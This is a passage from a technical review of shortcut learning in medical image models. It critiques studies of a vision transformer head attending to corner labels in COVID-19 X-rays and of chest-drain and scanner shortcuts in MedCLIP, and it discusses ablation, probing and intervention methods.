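The paper doesn't report checking which X-rays have text in the corner. It attributes the 62% to the share of X-rays with labels, but all three networks received the same 200 COVID-19 X-rays, and the share affected ranged from 62% to 88%. At least 53 X-rays must have been affected in DeiT-Base but not in ViT-B/16, so the share affected depends on the network as well as the labels.

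The head, L8H10, may respond to contrast in the corner rather than to text. Affected X-rays varied more in brightness in that corner but did not have significantly more edges (p = 0.622), which printed letters would normally add. The paper describes L8H10 as a corner-contrast detector. The network was trained on ordinary images, some of which contain writing, and some heads in CLIP respond to written words. But that training could not have taught L8H10 to associate a hospital's label with a disease. The label is therefore an irrelevant feature in the pretrained network, and it could become a spurious one only through training on X-rays.

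To test the corner's influence, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first replaced the top-left 56 × 56 pixels of the images with flat grey. Attention to the lungs rose from 0.0026 to 0.0202 per patch, but attention to the corner rose too, which they attribute to the contrast between the grey square and its surroundings. However, the nine corner patches cover only the top-left 48 × 48 pixels, so the head was attending more to patches that were entirely grey.

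They then used inpainting, which fills an area with a plausible continuation of the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others (0.99). This is good evidence that the contents of the corner influence where L8H10 attends. But inpainting removes contrast along with any text, so it can't show which of the two matters. Replacing the letters with meaningless shapes of the same contrast would help separate the two effects.

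The factor of 1.52 may also be partly a selection effect. An X-ray is more likely to count as affected if the lungs receive unusually little attention, and almost any change to such an image could raise that attention. Inpainting an equally large area elsewhere in the image would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't report this control.

### Removing the head from a classifier

To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set its output to zero in two publicly available ViTs. One had been fine-tuned on CheXpert, a collection of labelled chest X-rays, to choose among four findings and "no finding"; the other had been fine-tuned to detect pneumonia. The table shows the percentage of the 200 COVID-19 X-rays whose predicted class changed.

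| Classifier | Heads removed | All X-rays | Affected | Others | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | L8H10 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.340 |
| CheXpert | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.435 |

If L8H10 passed on a label that influenced the diagnosis, removing the head should have changed more diagnoses in affected X-rays than in the others. It didn't, but the test could have missed a fairly large difference. In the CheXpert classifier, removing L8H10 changed only ten diagnoses, six of them in affected X-rays, so the true difference between the groups could plausibly be as large as six percentage points in either direction.

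Muhumuza and Kalenzi also sorted the X-rays by L8H10's attention in the pretrained network. They don't report whether the head still attended to the corner in the two classifiers. Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that it might have, but those used only 200 images.

In the first experiment, they updated only the last two layers and the classifier, and the share of affected X-rays went from 61.5% to 61.0%, a difference of one X-ray. Updating those layers couldn't have changed the head's behaviour, because attention in layer 8 depends only on layers 1 to 8, which stayed frozen, so the difference must have some other cause.

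The second experiment updated all 12 layers for 15 passes through the data. Of the 123 affected X-rays, 121 remained affected, and the overall share rose to 62.5%. The mean ratio over all X-rays fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The behaviour therefore persisted after light fine-tuning, but the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning may entrench it is based on a net increase of two X-rays.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the head keeps attending to labels because they predict disease in the training data, so training never penalises this attention. They don't measure this correlation in their 200 images. The behaviour would also persist if the classifier didn't use it, because training would then put little pressure on the head to change.

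### Redundant or unused?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that inpainting proved the label signal is real, so the null results from ablation must mean that many components carry it. The first claim is weak because they showed that inpainting changed the head's attention but never measured whether it changed a diagnosis.

Removing three heads also doesn't rule out that the model ignores the label. Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe L7H2 and L9H3 as also carrying the label, but they selected these heads for low entropy and report no corner/lung ratio for either. The increase in affected diagnoses from 5% to 10% may just reflect a larger disturbance to the network. Removing these heads did not affect the labelled X-rays most, as it should have if the heads carried the label.

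The missing test is to remove the label and measure the change in diagnosis. Let $p(x)$ be the classifier's probability for a disease given X-ray $x$, and let $x'$ be the same X-ray with the label inpainted. The effect of the label, with and without head $h$, is

$$\Delta = p(x)-p(x'), \qquad \Delta^{(-h)} = p^{(-h)}(x)-p^{(-h)}(x').$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero across many labelled X-rays, and no larger than the effect of inpainting other areas of the same size, the classifier doesn't use the label. If $\Delta$ is large and stays large without the head, other components must carry the label's influence. If $\Delta$ disappears without the head, the label's influence depends on that head. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted X-rays and the classifiers, so the test would have required little extra work.

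DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a similar test on the convolutional network DenseNet-121. All the COVID-19 cases in its training data came from one collection and all the negative cases from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. The two collections marked the left or right side in different styles. The researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker more typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

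This shows that DenseNet-121 used the markers, but not where the network represents them. The positive images appear to come from the collection that Muhumuza and Kalenzi later used, and the negative ones came from ChestX-ray14. A ViT fine-tuned on the same combination would be a better subject for their ablation, because printed marks are known to predict the diagnosis in that data.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a similar test for another task, identifying frontal X-rays. A model trained on images with text became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, while models trained without text did well.

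### Attention to uninformative patches

A head may put most of its attention on a label and still pass on very little about it, because each patch contributes $\alpha_i v_i$, its attention weight $\alpha_i$ times its value vector $v_i$. The weights add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no patch has anything useful to collect. For example, a corner patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A lung patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, over five times as long, although the attention map would show almost nothing but the corner.

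*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports signs of this in a small ViT trained on ImageNet. A head in the last layer (relative depth 1.00) gave most of its attention to uninformative patches, such as background, and the value vectors for those patches were shorter than average. The paper suggests that heads learn this pattern because it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

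Other patches attract attention because the network stores information there. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as usual. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patch tokens became such outliers, starting around layer 15 of 40. They were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours. A linear probe identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. Yet a classifier that used a single outlier token reached 79.1% accuracy on pictures of aircraft, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. The outliers had apparently lost much of their local content and taken on information about the whole image.

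Darcet and colleagues trained new networks with extra tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches, which suggests that the registers had taken over the outliers' role.

A head that attends to the corner of an X-ray may therefore be collecting information about the lungs. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model attending more to a patch while using less of what it shows. They traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons near the middle of the network. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the outliers to any patch, and the class token's attention followed. Moving outliers onto misleading words in images improved robustness to those words by 43%. Outlier patches attract attention but lose their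 local content, which would explain why the words had less influence.

It isn't clear whether L8H10 works this way. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that patches that receive excessive attention cluster at image boundaries. Consistent with this, L8H10 attended more to the corner when it was blank grey. But outliers usually form in uniform areas, whereas the affected X-rays had more contrast in the corner, and inpainting usually reduced attention there.

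L8H10's attention to the corner tokens doesn't show whether they are outliers or how much the label affects the head's output. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found a patch in a DINOv2 Large model that attracted strong attention without being an outlier. They also found outliers in several smaller networks, so a Base-size ViT could have them too. For L8H10, an experimenter could measure the length of the corner tokens, the length of $\alpha_i v_i$ for each patch, and how much that contribution changes when the label is removed.

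### Rebuilding what an ablation removes

Removing L8H10 might have little effect even if the classifier uses the label, because the corner patches would still carry the label and heads in layers 9 to 12 could collect it from them.

Later components may even contribute more when an earlier one is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect for single heads, although the compensation was imperfect. Gandelsman and colleagues found signs of the effect in CLIP.

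Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, looked at how long a change to one feature lasts in a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The feature was distance from the camera. At each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to estimate the distance of the surface shown in each patch. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat w$ of length 1. For 20 pairs of indoor scenes that differed greatly in distance, Sanghavi replaced the part of each token along this direction with the corresponding part from the other scene:

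$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w + (h_{\text{other}}\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The table shows how much of the effect on the probe's estimate remained in later layers, as a percentage of the effect in the changed layer. Layers are numbered from 1.

| Layer changed | Relative depth | One layer later | Two layers later | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 53.5 | 32.3 | 5.7 |
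| 8 | 0.67 | 76.4 | 39.9 | 18.1 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 48.3 | – | 48.3 |

Sanghavi concludes that each layer uses the rest of the token to partly recompute distance, rather than just passing it on. If the model recomputed label information in a similar way, later layers could undo much of the effect of an edit in layer 8.

But the decay could also arise because each layer's probe has its own direction. An edit stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but if the probe directions in layers 1 and 3 are nearly at right angles, the layer 3 probe will miss a layer 1 edit that is still fully present. As the paper acknowledges, Sanghavi measured the effect on the probes, not on the network's classifications. Distance may also be easier to rebuild than a label, because many parts of a scene provide clues to distance, while a label occupies only a few patches.

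Removing several components together can reveal redundancy directly. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) did this with the four registers of a small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register with its average lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by only about 0.01, while replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. In the X-ray classifier, removing more heads caused no similar jump, and the additional changes weren't concentrated in the affected X-rays.

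Such experiments need controls for the size of the disturbance. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared each mean ablation with a control that shuffled the numbers in the change it made to the residual stream, which preserved the size of the change but not its content. In DeiT-Small, a standard ViT, real ablations of attention layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of mixing tokens, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled controls for the joint removals showed much less of this increase. A similar control for the three heads would show whether their content mattered or whether any disturbance of that size would change about 10% of diagnoses.

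*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads that become important only after the main heads are removed. Removing the correct set of three heads identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while removing other sets that did similar damage gave 0.40. An experimenter could search for backups to L8H10 in the same way, but there would be little reason to unless removing the label changed the diagnosis.

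## Layer-by-layer probes of a medical image-text model

Chest drains are a better-documented shortcut in X-rays than the corner labels that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at different layers of the image encoder of MedCLIP, a contrastive image-text model for chest X-rays. They report signs of scanner differences in early layers and of drains in late ones. Experiments with artificial shortcuts support this order in convolutional networks, but the MedCLIP results are weak evidence for it. The probes also can't show whether MedCLIP's classifications depend on either feature.

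### Why a chest drain is a shortcut

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. When an X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax shows a drain, someone has usually already made the diagnosis. Hospital collections contain many X-rays taken after treatment, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the trapped air. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

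*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. It used AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Each test set had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the negatives had a drain. AUROC was 0.847 when all the positives had drains and 0.767 when none did. On X-rays from another collection, NIH-CXR14, it was 0.811 with drains and 0.655 without.

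The two sets of positives come from different patients, so the drain may not explain the whole difference. Doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which may be easier to see, although a drained lung may have partly re-expanded.

A chest drain can also lead a model to report a pneumothorax that isn't there. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that made this error and, when prompted for evidence, gave a chest drain in its output.

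### Drains and errors in CLIP-based models

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six contrastive models, including MedCLIP, without further training. They compared each X-ray with a text naming the disease and with "Chest No Findings". Because positives were rare, they used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how many cases a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. With $r$ for the share of positive images, they adjusted it as

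$$\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{adj}} = 1-\frac{\log \mathrm{AUPRC}}{\log r},$$

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Five of the six models scored higher on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. CXR-CLIP did not, but its AUROC for pneumothorax on another collection was only 0.45, so there was little accuracy for a missing drain to reduce. Reliance on drains is a plausible cause of the gap in the other five. But the positives with and without drains come from different patients, as in Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' test, so other differences between the patients could also explain it.

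### Seventeen probes on a frozen encoder

MedCLIP's image encoder in this experiment is a ResNet-50 with 16 building blocks. Pedersen and colleagues attached a probe to each block and another to the final average-pooling layer. Each probe uses a block's activations averaged over all positions in the image. They kept the encoder frozen and trained each probe only on its own loss.

They trained separate probes for three tasks: pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, pneumothorax on PadChest, and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on PadChest. PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, has no drain labels here, but it has X-rays from two makes of scanner, Imaging Dynamics (IDC) and Philips.

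The table gives the final probe's AUROC and the blocks where Pedersen and colleagues describe a change in the probes' confidence. The relative depths are correct only if they number the blocks from 1.

| Task | Positives in test set | AUROC, all | AUROC by subgroup | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH-CXR14 | 2,665 | 0.839 | Drain 0.840, no drain 0.812 | Block 13 (0.81) |
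| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 1,866 | 0.905 | IDC 0.917, Philips 0.893 | Blocks 4–6 (0.25–0.38) and 13 (0.81) |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 82 | 0.875 | IDC 0.852, Philips 0.801 | Block 3 (0.19) |

Scores for patients with and without drains differ by only 0.028, but this comparison could easily miss a drain shortcut. Each subgroup apparently has its own negatives, so a classifier that responded only to drains would score 0.5 in both if the labels were correct. In Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' test, no negative has a drain, so the same classifier would score 1.0 on positives with drains and 0.5 on those without.

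The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled the images of patients with a pneumothorax, but a network labelled those of patients without one. It marked drains in 10,494 of the latter 22,931 images (46%), which is implausibly high for such patients. The network also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three labelled "no drain".

### A scanner shortcut in the final probe

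For pneumothorax on PadChest, the overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC for either scanner alone. This can happen only if the probe ranks pairs of X-rays from different scanners better than pairs from the same scanner. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.945 for the different-scanner pairs, nearly all of which consist of a positive X-ray from the Philips scanner and a negative one from the IDC scanner.

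The probe could do this by giving every Philips X-ray a higher score. That would have fit its training data better, because pneumothorax was over seven times as common among Philips X-rays as among IDC ones (0.64% against 0.08%). Cardiomegaly was about equally common on both scanners (9.3% and 8.7%), and the overall AUROC for cardiomegaly falls between the two subgroup AUROCs.

This is better evidence of a scanner shortcut than the confidence curves, but it isn't conclusive. The test set has only 82 positives, four of them from IDC scanners, and patients examined on the IDC scanners may have been healthier. The calculation also covers only the final probe, so it can't show at what depth scanner information appears.

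### Calibration and confidence

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the disease is present; for example, 70% of the X-rays given a probability of 0.7 should show the disease. None of the final probes was well calibrated. The cardiomegaly probe came closest, and its calibration did not really differ between scanners. The PadChest pneumothorax probe was the worst. On NIH-CXR14, calibration was slightly better for patients with drains.

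These faults may come from the probes rather than the encoder. When Sourget and colleagues used MedCLIP with text labels, nearly all its probabilities were around 0.5, whereas the probes were overconfident.

To follow confidence through the network, Pedersen and colleagues measured how far each probe's probability $f(x)$ lay from 0.5, on average over $n$ X-rays:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} |f(x)-0.5|.$$

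On NIH-CXR14, confidence was low and stable until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax but stayed below 0.25 for those without one. In the second group, confidence was higher for patients with a drain than for those without. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this late separation as consistent with a local shortcut.

However, the main separation is between patients with and without the disease, which would also appear if the late blocks detected the pneumothorax itself. The difference between negatives with and without drains is more relevant, but $C$ is 0.4 for probabilities of both 0.1 and 0.9. Higher confidence could therefore mean either more false alarms or more certainty that the patient is healthy.

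For pneumothorax on PadChest, all the curves jumped at block 3 and then stayed stable. Pedersen and colleagues find this consistent with a diffuse shortcut, such as a scanner's characteristic noise. They add that IDC images also have a local feature, an "R" marker in the corner, so the curves can't show which kind of shortcut is involved.

The positions of the jumps may partly reflect how ResNet-50 is built. Its blocks come in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, and the number of channels doubles from each group to the next. Blocks 3 and 13 lie at the boundaries of these groups, so the probes around them differ in how many inputs they receive. Confidence in cardiomegaly also rose at block 13, although Pedersen and colleagues saw no sign of a shortcut there.

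The low confidence in the early blocks is also puzzling. Only 3.1% of the NIH-CXR14 training images were positive, so a probe that had learned only this proportion would give every X-ray a probability of 0.031, with a confidence of 0.47. Values far below that suggest that the early probes had not finished training or that the training gave extra weight to positives. Either way, low confidence doesn't show that a block lacks information about the drain.

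### Artificial noise and squares

Pedersen and colleagues say their results agree with *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), whose experiment has a much clearer comparison. Boland and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,914 CheXpert images to detect pneumothorax. One network learned from the original images, and others learned from copies with an artificial shortcut in every positive image and no negative ones. The shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

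After training, the researchers fitted probes at different depths and compared confidence between the networks. When the shortcut was noise, the biased network was far more confident than the clean one in the earliest layers. When it was either kind of square, a large difference appeared only in later layers. The networks differed only in their training images, so the shortcut must have caused the difference. Pedersen and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had no version of MedCLIP trained on images without drains.

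The next table gives results for the final output. The detection gap is the difference between the share of pneumothoraces found in images with the shortcut and the share found in images without it. Arrows go from the result for the network trained on clean images to the result for the one trained on biased images.

| Shortcut | Detection gap | AUROC, shortcut equally common in both classes | AUROC, no shortcut |
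|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.131 → 1.000 | 0.709 → 0.489 | 0.754 → 0.491 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.020 → 1.000 | 0.755 → 0.533 | 0.754 → 0.599 |
| Square, random place | 0.015 → 0.991 | 0.752 → 0.554 | 0.754 → 0.704 |

All three shortcuts almost completely controlled the diagnosis. On images without a shortcut, the network trained with randomly placed squares still recognised much of the disease, while the one trained with noise did no better than chance. Perhaps a shortcut available in the first layers makes later layers less likely to learn anything else, though the experiment doesn't test this.

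The probes may exaggerate the difference in depth because they average over the whole image. Suppose a detector gives 1 wherever it finds its feature and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 for noise that covers the image, but 0.01 for a square that covers 1% of it. An early layer could therefore detect the square clearly and still give the probe a weak signal. Taking the maximum over positions instead would avoid this problem.

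Boland and colleagues also reduced reliance on shortcuts by training the intermediate layers directly. They made a biased network's probes imitate those of a "teacher" network trained on a small clean set. Imitating the teacher at five intermediate layers as well as the output reduced the detection gaps to 0.377 for noise, 0.079 for the fixed square and 0.032 for the random one, compared with 0.831, 0.662 and 0.424 for imitating only the output. This supports treating more than the last layer, but they chose the five layers at random in each pass through the data, so the result doesn't show that noise needs treatment in early layers and squares in late ones.

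The order may not hold for transformers. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, a small watermark had its largest effect earlier in DeiT-Ti than in the convolutional networks.

### Information that a probe can use and a model can ignore

A probe is a new classifier that learns correlations from its own training data. MedCLIP was not trained on PadChest, so if the final probe gives Philips X-rays higher scores, it probably learned from PadChest that Philips images show pneumothorax more often. This only requires MedCLIP's encoder to preserve some difference between the scanners, which may not affect how MedCLIP matches images with text. Drains are a more plausible shortcut in MedCLIP itself, because its pretraining data included CheXpert.

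*ICON decomposition* (2026) compares a clean model with one that relies on an image artifact, using the same test images for both. Linear probes showed only small and inconsistent differences between the two models. In a test with timestamps, the importance a probe assigned to them followed their correlation with other features in the test data, while ICON's estimate of their importance stayed below 1%.

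Probes can also be misleading about which layers affect a model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers trained to count objects. They swapped tokens between images to see which ones affected the answer, and trained probes to read the count from the tokens. Object tokens in the middle layers strongly affected the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. In the last layer, probes read the count from object tokens accurately, but swapping those tokens had no effect on the answer.

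A linear probe can also miss information that is present. When Sourget and colleagues tried to read a patient's sex from MedCLIP's image vectors, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.59, but a small neural network reached 0.94.

### Interventions on shortcut concepts

In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, an ICML workshop paper, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) combine tracing with interventions. They first run automated concept discovery on a model trained with a shortcut to find recurring visual patterns. They then trace these patterns through the layers and check whether they predict the label, both on data with the original bias and on data without it.

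The candidate shortcut patterns predicted the label under the original bias but lost their predictive value when the bias changed. The researchers then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the bias. The patterns were still distinct and tied to particular image regions, and they predicted the label again when the researchers restored the bias in the data. A model can thus represent a shortcut clearly without having learned to rely on it, and a test on biased data may not distinguish such a model from one that does rely on it.

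The patterns could be traced through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information across positions. The method tracks patterns by their location in the image, so it would likely lose them there even if the information survived. Weakening the shortcut patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use interventions to measure depth as well. They run a network on an image $x$ and on a copy $x'$ without the shortcut. At layer $\ell$, they replace the activations at the shortcut's position in the first run with those from the second, and then run the remaining layers. With $z$ for the original class score and $z_\ell$ for the score after the replacement, the share of the shortcut's effect that this removes is

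$$W_\ell = \frac{z(x)-z_\ell}{z(x)-z(x')}.$$

On Waterbirds, $W_\ell$ typically fell to a low level at a relative depth of 0.61 in a ResNet-50 and 0.57 in a ViT-B/16, and stayed there. By that depth, the background's influence had spread beyond the background's own positions. In a standard ViT, $W_\ell$ must reach zero by the end of the network, because the classifier uses only the class token and the replacement changes only patch tokens. $W_\ell$ therefore shows how deep in the network the shortcut can still be removed at the background's positions, but not which layer first detects it.

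Researchers could use the same procedure to test how drains affect MedCLIP. They would inpaint each X-ray to make a drain-free copy, then measure the change in MedCLIP's image-text similarity score. Using this score avoids any correlation that a probe might introduce.
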